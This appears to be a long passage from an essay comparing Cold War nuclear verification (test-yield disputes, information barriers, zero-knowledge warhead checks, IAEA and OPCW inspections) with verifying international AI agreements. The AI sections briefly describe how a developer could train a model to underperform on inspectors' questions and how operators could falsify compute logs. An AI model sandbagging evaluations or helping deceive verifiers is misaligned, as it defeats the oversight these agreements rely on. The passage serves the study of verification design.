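If *b* is 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.467, so the estimate is 10^0.467, or about 2.9, times the true yield. A permitted 150-kiloton test therefore looks like one of about 440 kilotons. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes (1991) fitted a slope of 0.79 for the Soviet site, which would lower the estimate to about 416 kilotons.

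The United States had already made this mistake with one of its own bombs. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the deep rock also absorbs little seismic energy, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The table shows the effect of applying half the correction, taking the full correction as 0.35 and *b* as 0.75.

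| Correction | A 150-kiloton test reads as | Tests read as violations above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 kilotons | 51 kilotons |
| Half | 257 kilotons | 88 kilotons |
| Full | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

In terms of the previous section's game, the panel raised the detection rate *p* by accepting a much higher false-alarm rate *q*.

Opponents of the treaty thought even half was too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that tests once estimated at near 300 kilotons had become legal on paper. Suspicion was reasonable, since the government wanted a test ban and had just revised its evidence in the ban's favour, and especially since the constants in the official formula were secret. But the correction had a basis in geology that didn't depend on the administration,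 and the Longshot result was already twelve years old.

The method also had random error. American officials described it as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and that a government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error. A 200-kiloton test might just as easily have been measured at 250.

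By May 1988 the public evidence favoured the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment published a recalculation that put the average yield of the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 at 149.7 kilotons. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit, but so did about as many American tests by the same method. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology.

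Some of this agreement came from a few closely connected people. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Sykes, who supplied the recalculation, sat on its advisory panel. The evidence from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is more persuasive, because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and needed tests to do so. Its statistical studies found that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

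The administration did not change its position. In June 1988 the head of the arms control agency repeated the charge of a likely Soviet violation. When members of Congress asked why, he treated the uncertainty of the measurement as evidence of a violation, answering that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

### Two explosions

Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic readings with an American method called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface tracks how quickly it shortens over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the cable shortens faster.

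The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that seismic readings would be just as accurate once someone had calibrated the Soviet site. It suggested using CORRTEX for the calibration and then dropping it, since it required foreign crews at the test site. The physicist Frederick Lamb also described such methods as more intrusive than seismic ones. If the crew misjudged the distance between the cable and the device by one metre, the CORRTEX estimate for a test near 150 kilotons would be off by about 50 kilotons.

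At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to a joint experiment, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. Each country would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site. Both countries would measure each explosion, using cables at the test site and their own seismic stations far away.

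The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS, in a story headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", reported that Soviet stations thousands of kilometres away had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and it was probably right, since a 140-kiloton test can easily read as 163 on an instrument accurate to a factor of 1.3. But American officials had been less forgiving of high readings from Soviet tests.

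The Soviet test, often called Shagan after the testing area, followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to Soviet press reports translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), an American government series, the device was 642 metres underground and the delegation included 46 American experts. An American team had been at the site since April, drilling and installing sensors. The Soviet Union had invited journalists, including some from the United States, France and China.

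Sykes cites a New York Times report that American instruments on site at Shagan measured 115 kilotons and Soviet instruments measured 122. Sykes and a colleague found that the seismic readings agreed with those figures once they allowed for the cooler rock. Without that allowance, the Nevada formula would have put the yield of an explosion this size at roughly 330 to 350 kilotons.

Scientists now had a yield that both sides had measured on site, and the magnitude that distant stations had recorded for the same explosion. Together these help to determine *a* for the Soviet site, and so to re-estimate the yield of every earlier test there. The offer was more than cheap talk, in the previous section's sense, because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a government that had been cheating for years would hardly have offered its accuser the means to prove it.

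In 1991 Sykes still estimated five Soviet tests at 157 to 170 kilotons. He judged them consistent with compliance, but could not rule out that some had exceeded the limit by about 10%.

All the yields given here for the two explosions come from press reports, because the official figures were still classified in 1991. Van der Vink and Paine cite testimony that Soviet negotiators had proposed publishing the figures and that the American side refused. Rival states can evidently satisfy each other without sharing the evidence with anyone else.

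### What the experiment changed

On the day of the Soviet test, the White House said in a statement (held by the Reagan Library) that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. In 1990 the two governments completed a new verification protocol that provided for on-site measurement, exchanges of test data and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate consented unanimously that September, and ratification followed on 11 December.

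The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with ratification. The experiment did remove the stated objection, and it accustomed both militaries to foreign crews drilling beside their weapons. But relations had improved before it took place. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls the project a product of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that in September 1987 the two governments announced the talks that led to the experiment, during the same meetings at which they agreed in principle to abolish their intermediate-range missiles. Private scientists began cooperating even earlier, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences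 set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site.

Van der Vink and Paine go further and call the argument over measurement largely spurious. In their view, American officials who wanted to keep testing used doubts about verification to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so this is one side's account. But they quote a former senior Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The method works only on tests that a country announces, so the time spent on it was taken from work on policing a total ban. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had gone along largely to avoid offending Washington while seeking agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces.

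Later events fit their reading. When George H. W. Bush's administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said that the new procedures would have to operate for an undefined period before it would consider tighter limits. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before ratification, so the Americans never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion.

It is harder to tell how much the experiment affected the accusation itself. In February 1990 the Bush administration's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The joint measurements may have prompted the change, but so may the change of president or the collapse of communist governments across Eastern Europe a few months earlier.

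Many participants thought the personal contact mattered most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, valued the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists more than any measurement technique. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, considered the experiment the key to all later collaboration between the two countries' laboratories. These recollections come from people whose collaboration went well, and they appear on a website that celebrates it, but the laboratories did keep working together after the Soviet Union dissolved.

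No neutral party took part. Each side believed the readings because its own people had installed its own instruments, and in return each had to admit the other to a secret site. For the United States, having its own people and instruments on site mattered more than accuracy. The administration had already dismissed seismologists' good reasons for thinking the Soviet Union was complying.

### A version for AI

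*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) opens with the 1988 experiment and concludes that verification is among the AI topics best suited to joint research by rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also cites the experiment and argues that every country gains if all adopt the same verification tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University asks Chinese and American scientists to treat verifiable safety as shared scientific work, with checks that do not expose model weights.

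Engineers have begun building parts of what such work would need. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), a post by the hardware firm Amodo, names the experiment as an inspiration. Amodo is piloting re-execution on a rack of Nvidia chips, with taps on the network traffic. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test cluster on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo mentions no Chinese participants in either project, and without them the projects are closer to the work American laboratories did on CORRTEX before 1988 than to the joint experiment.

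A close copy of the experiment would need a training run of agreed size at a data centre in each country. Engineers from both sides would attach power meters and network taps, rerun samples of the work, and compare their totals with the host's declared figures. A throwaway model trained on public text would be enough, so neither side would have to expose anything valuable. The exercise could also help with remote monitoring by showing how much computation a data centre does for a given amount of power.

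An AI experiment could not reproduce the seismic half of the 1988 system. A 150-kiloton explosion registers on seismometers around the world whether or not the host announces it. A country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large salt cavern, which by Sykes's figures weakens the P waves by a factor of about 70. But the Office of Technology Assessment found no believable way to hide a test above ten kilotons from a good seismic network. The two countries could therefore use CORRTEX mainly for announced tests and seismometers to detect secret ones. A forbidden training run emits no signal that distinguishes it from permitted work, and an operator can spread it across several ordinary data centres, so the experiment would mainly improve the checking of declared sites.

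The treaty also limited a single number. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, explains that much of the comparison between nuclear arms control and AI rests on a similar assumption, that counting one scarce resource, chips in place of uranium or plutonium, addresses most of the danger. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that limiting totals such as training compute would be enough. Two training runs of the same size can produce very different models, and a rule about what a model may do would need a different kind of check.

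The operator of a data centre has more control over the evidence than the host of a nuclear test, because the operator runs the software that writes the logs, while the host cannot shape the shock wave in the rock at will. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that a government might enlist its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the verifier. That rules out most ordinary computer security, which relies on trusting at least one of them. Hardly anyone was working on the problem in early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one approach, which builds the guarantees into the chips.

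*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* nevertheless follows the 1988 pattern, in that the United States and China would each run its own verification effort. Each would then face a problem that the CORRTEX crews faced in a milder form. Van der Vink and Paine note that if a host placed the device at one end of its canister instead of the middle, the apparent yield could change by a factor of three or four, and that the materials inside could shift it by another 20 to 30%. To trust its cable measurement, the verifier had to know something about how the host had packed the canister, but the more it learned about the contents, the closer it came to learning the weapon's design.

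## Checking a warhead without seeing it: the Trilateral Initiative

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to let international inspectors confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium without learning the weapon's design. The IAEA checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors would have to measure the secret object itself, whereas the crews measuring nuclear tests in 1988 had needed to know a little about how the host had packed its device.

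*Trilateral U.S.-Russian-IAEA Site Visits* dates the initiative's launch to 17 September 1996, when the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, met Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, and the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. Mikhailov had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada eight years earlier. Both countries had more weapon plutonium than they needed, some of it still in the shape it had inside a warhead. The United States had already opened 12 tonnes of nuclear material to the IAEA in 1993, but could take it back at any time. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the new system would have made such a commitment permanent.

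Warhead designs were kept secret for legal as well as security reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries build nuclear weapons. The negotiators took this to cover the IAEA too, so showing its inspectors a warhead design could have broken the treaty.

The negotiators considered having inspectors identify warheads by model, or follow them from the moment they came off their missiles, but settled for having inspectors accept containers of secret plutonium parts without trying to establish that the parts came from warheads. The negotiators also assumed that a state might change the strategic balance by secretly taking back about 1% of the monitored stock, and used that figure to decide how many containers to check. If 1% of the containers in a large store were fakes, inspectors with a perfect instrument would have to measure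 about 300, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

### Inside the information barrier

The working group first looked for an instrument that could measure a warhead part freely but was physically unable to pick up anything secret. It found none, so it enclosed the IAEA's usual instruments, which reveal a great deal, in an information barrier that lets out only an agreed answer. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design, known as AVNG.

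An operator puts the closed container into a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One measures the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Each form, or isotope, of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the readings show whether plutonium is present and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapon plutonium. The other detector counts neutrons, which plutonium-240 releases in small bursts, and the pattern of bursts gives the mass of plutonium-240.

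A computer in a shielded cabinet combines the two. If the neutrons indicate 132 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6% of the plutonium, the total is 132 ÷ 0.066, or 2,000 grams. The computer then compares its results with three agreed thresholds:

- plutonium is present;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1;
- the mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

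For each test, the inspector sees a green light for yes or a red light for no. The thresholds have to stay fixed, because an inspector who could reset them could work out the secret values. If the mass were known to be between 0 and 10 kilograms, for example, the inspector could set each new threshold at the middle of the remaining range, and ten answers would give the mass to within about 10 grams.

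The rest of the design keeps the readings inside the system. The computers have no hard drives, their programs are stored in read-only memory, and the readings disappear when the power goes off. Operators can only press simple switches, and each line in or out carries signals in only one direction. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

The instrument also has an open mode, in which inspectors measure non-secret samples and see the full readings. The circuits that control the mode share only power with the measuring equipment, so a dishonest builder would find it hard to make the equipment measure correctly in open mode and falsely in secure mode. Two early American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and the engineers took a long time to trace them because secrecy kept them from seeing what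 was going wrong.

### The thresholds in practice

American engineers showed the first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The following summer they used the second to measure a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. They set the minimum mass at 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its arsenal contains at least that much.

Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov built the AVNG itself and demonstrated it in June 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, give the thresholds as plutonium present, a ratio below 0.1 and a mass above 2 kilograms. The lights came out as they should:

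| Test sample | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | green | red | red |

The instrument also gave the correct result for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The laboratory had made a fourth plutonium sample, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10. Both values were exactly at the thresholds, where an instrument is most likely to err. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of this sample.

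The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, kept in touch by telephone, and watched video of the morning's work each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on screen. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. These checks showed that the Russians had filmed the video that day, but not what was inside the cabinet.

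### Who touches the instrument last

The warhead's owner worries that the instrument contains a hidden transmitter or memory, while the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the lights green whatever is in the container. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the owner's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Either check is fairly easy alone, but each side wants to examine the instrument last, in private, because the other could tamper with it afterwards. Once the instrument has measured a secret object, the owner will be reluctant to let the inspector take it home.

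MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the instrument together, keep it simple, and refuse any part that only one of them understands. The owner then checks several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle.

Suppose there are ten copies and the owner has secretly altered five. The cheat works if the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles an unaltered one. The probability of this is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%, and no other number of altered copies gives the owner a better chance. If the inspector dismantles two copies, the owner does best by altering three, and the chance falls to 17.5%. This assumes that dismantling a copy would reveal any alteration.

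The inspector also has to keep the chosen copy safe until the measurement, in a building the owner controls. Testing it there is difficult because the plutonium samples would belong to the owner. An inspector could bring a device that imitates the detectors' electrical signals, but it would test everything except the detectors. MacArthur and colleagues admit that nobody yet understands well how random selection would work in practice, and they don't address the case where one side is not committed to the agreement.

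Joint design is especially important because an inspector learns so little from the lights. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, another Los Alamos paper, judged that they give more confidence than a closed box would, "but not a great deal more". Even with a perfect instrument, the owner could cheat because they know the thresholds. If the minimum were 2 kilograms, the owner of a 3.5-kilogram component could keep back almost 1.5 kilograms and still get three green lights.

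### Britain and Norway change places

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began testing whether a country without them could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. For the first exercises, in Norway in 2008 and 2009, they swapped roles to avoid passing on weapons knowledge. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power, and British experts played inspectors from "Luvania". Torland took apart a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, reports that their jointly designed information barrier confirmed the cobalt all four times.

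The seals and inspection procedures caused more problems than the instrument did. Seals peeled off painted walls. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts, so some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. The hosts covered sensitive tools with shrouds, which could also have concealed stolen material. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

Measurements also could not establish that the object was the declared bomb, which the two governments call the initialization problem. Inspectors can follow a sealed container from room to room and detect whether anyone opens it, but this does not show whether the owner put a fake inside at the start.

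The teams had a different problem in December 2010, when Norwegians played the inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers had told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, the two governments' 2015 report, says that the inspectors could not identify routes for removing material and did not develop a suitable inspection plan. Information barriers protect an object's secrets, but inspectors also need to know about the building it is in.

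The 2015 report separates trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, which rests on evidence, and warns that friendly inspectors may mistake trust for confidence. This may partly explain the high marks both teams gave in 2009, since relations had grown warmer during that exercise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* says an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence can also vanish quickly.

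At a London workshop in 2011, delegates from the United States and twelve countries without nuclear weapons discussed building a dedicated facility for dismantling warheads under inspection. Existing weapons plants were not designed for foreign visitors, and inspections would disrupt their work. The delegates thought a dedicated site might help but noted that it could cost too much and would leave many technical problems unsolved.

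### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier is needed because the instrument takes secret readings. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid taking them. Their scheme borrows the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors compare each item with a reference warhead that they already believe to be real.

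The owner places an item between a neutron source and an array of detectors. These are small tubes in which passing neutrons leave bubbles, with no electronics to tamper with. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly puts bubbles into each detector beforehand. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give the rule:

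preload + expected count = agreed maximum

The maximum is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the way. Here it is 1,000, and the other numbers are invented:

| Detector | Expected from a real warhead | Preload | Total for a real warhead | Total for a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| B | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 900 |

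The inspector knew in advance that a real warhead gives a count of about 1,000 everywhere. The fake lets too many neutrons through at A and too few at C. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so both differences stand out.

The preloads also need to vary randomly. If the owner put exactly 700 bubbles into detector A every time, the total would vary by about 17 instead of 32, because only the 300 bubbles added during the measurement would vary. An inspector who saw enough results could work backwards from 17 to 300. When the preload varies randomly in the same way as the measurement, the total varies like any other count of 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing from the variation.

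An owner could still try to pass off a fake by preparing preloads to match it. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the inspected item. If the owner has prepared one honest set and one dishonest set, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will pair them the opposite way from what the owner planned, and both results will then look wrong. The owner's chance of escaping detection in five such rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

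In a computer simulation, Glaser and colleagues made fakes by replacing tungsten rings in a test object with lead ones. When the test was set to wrongly reject 5% of genuine objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1% of the fakes.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then tested the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They arranged steel and aluminium cubes under a black hood and compared the patterns using seven detectors, with a maximum of 1,191 bubbles. A matching pattern gave a flat result. They easily caught a reversed pattern, an added steel cube and a missing one. Swapping one steel cube for aluminium was harder to spot, though chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 77 tries. The experiment demonstrated the principle, but it used no plutonium and viewed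 each pattern from only one angle.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, describe more serious problems in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The comparison shows only that items are alike, so if the reference and all the other items are empty containers, every test will succeed. Glaser and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile, reasonably assuming that a state would not arm its missiles with fakes, but inspectors would then have to guard that warhead between inspections.

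The secrecy also depends on the test going well. When the totals are not flat, they reveal part of the preload, and so part of the design. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the physicist John Finney counted this as a strength, because an owner who tampers with the preloads risks exposing secrets. But Marleau and colleagues note that an honest owner can also lose secrets. If someone misaligns the warhead slightly, its edges start to show, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors display the entire preload.

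### Why no treaty used these methods

American and Russian treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which each side could count without looking inside a warhead. When Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Helsinki in 1997, no treaty had required the destruction of warheads, according to testimony to the US Senate published by NTI, an American non-profit. They agreed that the next treaty, START III, should do so, but their governments never concluded it.

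The Trilateral Initiative lost support around the same time. By November 2001 negotiators had almost agreed on a model contract between the IAEA and a nuclear power, and had largely settled how inspections would begin at one storage site in each country. But George W. Bush's administration rejected a wider disarmament agenda that included the Initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen than Yeltsin's had been. In 2002 the two governments declared the project a success and ended it. Rockwood and Shea, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model contract could still be used.

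Shea quotes the working group's conclusion that no technical problem prevented the Initiative from going ahead. That conclusion applied to plutonium already in storage, for which inspectors did not have to prove that anything was a warhead. A treaty on dismantling warheads would have required more, and the delegates in London in 2011 agreed that the technology still needed major development. The Initiative ended for political reasons, but the initialization problem would have remained even if relations had been better. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) records that by April 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms had expired with nothing to replace it.

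### From warheads to model weights

A secret AI model could go through much the same procedure. The developer would load the weights into a sealed computer, which would run an agreed test and release only a pass or fail. Confidential computing aims to do this with features built into chips. Engineers from both sides could design the system together, try it in open mode on a model whose weights are public, and choose at random between identical machines. Taking an AI chip apart to look for hidden flaws would be far harder than checking the deliberately simple computers in the AVNG.

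Comparing two models is much easier than comparing two warheads. A cryptographic commitment can show that two files are identical, without any random variation or need for alignment. Marleau and colleagues add that zero-knowledge proofs can in principle confirm the result of any computation, though doing so takes a lot of computing time.

The initialization problem applies here too. A commitment can show that the model under test is the one the developer registered last month, but not that it is the one an army uses. For a public service, inspectors could send questions at random times and check the answers against the registered model, much as they might pick a reference warhead from a deployed missile. A government is unlikely to allow that for a secret military system.

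Inspectors would also struggle to find a good equivalent of the isotope ratio. Plutonium emits the same gamma rays whether or not anyone is testing it, but a developer could train a model to do badly on questions that look like an inspector's.

The largest difference between warheads and AI models is that models can be copied. A developer who deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere, whereas dismantling a warhead under inspection leaves its owner with one fewer. A leak would also be worse, because a rival who copied a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, while one who learned a warhead's design would still need plutonium and a factory.

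## UN inspectors in Iraq and Iran: how a neutral body gains and loses its standing

The Trilateral Initiative ended before the IAEA could inspect any warhead plutonium, but the agency's inspectors check civilian nuclear material in most of the world, and several proposals for an AI inspectorate take the agency as their model. In one year its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Few of those conclusions cause disputes. Disputes start when the inspected state has powerful enemies, as Iraq did in the 1990s and Iran does now.

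### Accounts, seals and swabs

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check the declaration. The central calculation is a stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150, it should hold 1,050. If inspectors measure 1,046, they have to judge whether measurement error explains the missing 4 kilograms.

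Measuring everything at every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal containers and leave cameras running. While the seals stay intact and the footage has no gaps, they can rely on their last measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and if it is lost, inspectors have to measure again.

Accounts and seals cover only what a state has declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The agency then added environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in bomb material, so the share in a few particles can show what a plant has been making.

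The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, replaces the label on each sample with a code. It shares the analysis with about two dozen other laboratories in roughly a dozen countries, including the United States and Russia. Their analysts do not know which country a sample came from. The results sometimes help the inspected state. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. Two years later, after examining parts supplied by Pakistan, the agency concluded that the evidence on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

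### Why opposed laboratories can do the work of a neutral one

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans those weapons. It sends samples to outside laboratories that must keep passing its tests in analysis, reporting and chain of custody (the record of who held a sample at each moment), according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. Inspectors split a sample where they collect it, and at least two independent laboratories analyse the portions, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*.

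On the way, the samples pass through the OPCW's own laboratory, which gives them new codes. In slides for a 2026 conference in Turkey, Atas shows that each outside laboratory also receives a blank, which is similar material without the chemical, and a control, which contains a chemical that the OPCW has added.

Suppose a laboratory wants to please its government by reporting nerve agent in a clean sample. It has two clean vials, the sample and a blank, and their coded labels do not show which is which. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of reporting nerve agent in the blank and exposing itself. A laboratory that wants to hide an agent takes a similar risk, because the vial it reports as clean may be the positive control. Cheating is still possible, since analysts who read the newspapers may guess which vial is the sample.

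Using two laboratories helps most when their governments want different answers. The numbers in the table below are invented. Each laboratory gives in to its government 30% of the time when the truth is inconvenient for that government, and neither makes honest mistakes.

| The two governments | Chance that both laboratories report nerve agent in a clean sample |
|---|---|
| Both want a positive result, and the laboratories coordinate | 30% |
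| Both want a positive result, and the laboratories act separately | 9% |
| One wants a positive result and the other a negative one | 0% |

In the last row, neither laboratory is neutral, but one has no reason to invent an agent, so everyone can believe a positive result that both report. Kydd's biased mediators were credible for the same reason when they said something their own side would rather not hear. Rival states can therefore use several partisan laboratories with conflicting loyalties instead of finding one that they all consider neutral, which may not exist.

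The drawback is that the laboratories can deadlock. If the sample does contain nerve agent, the reluctant laboratory will deny it 30% of the time, leaving the inspectors with no agreed result. Agreement between laboratories also does not show where a sample came from.

### Russia's challenges to the OPCW

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for help, and OPCW laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the nerve agent correctly. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, and that the OPCW's report had left this out.

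The OPCW replied that its own staff had put an ingredient of BZ into the control sample. Such samples guard against dishonest laboratories, but this one had given Lavrov what looked like suppressed evidence. The OPCW does not publicly name the laboratories it uses in such cases. This secrecy protects them from pressure, and that April the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers for trying to hack the OPCW's network. But the secrecy also stops a sceptical public from checking whether the laboratories had conflicting loyalties.

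Russia had a better argument about Syria. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, OPCW inspectors judged the site too dangerous to visit and relied partly on samples collected by others, so the chain of custody did not start at the site. But samples from the site that the Syrian government, Russia's ally, handed over also contained sarin. Joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

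In 2019 the OPCW concluded that attackers had probably used chlorine in another Syrian town, Douma. Russia publicised leaked objections from two former inspectors. The OPCW stood by its conclusion and said the two had not seen all the evidence.

By then the OPCW had the power to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks as well as identify the chemicals. Its members had voted 82 to 24 for the change in June 2018. Russia opposed it, arguing that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could assign blame. Concluding that a government's air force dropped sarin means accusing that government of a crime, which is more serious than the embarrassment it may face when inspectors confirm only that sarin was present.

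These disputes involve both impartiality and perceived neutrality. An inspectorate is impartial in its method if the same evidence would lead it to the same finding whichever state it was inspecting. It is perceived as neutral if the states affected by its findings believe it is not helping their enemies. Split samples and codes protect impartiality but do much less for perceived neutrality, which depends on who employs the inspectors, who else receives their information and what other governments do with the findings.

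### Iraq and its borrowed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had to start quickly and had little money, so governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States also provided a U-2 spy plane with an American pilot.

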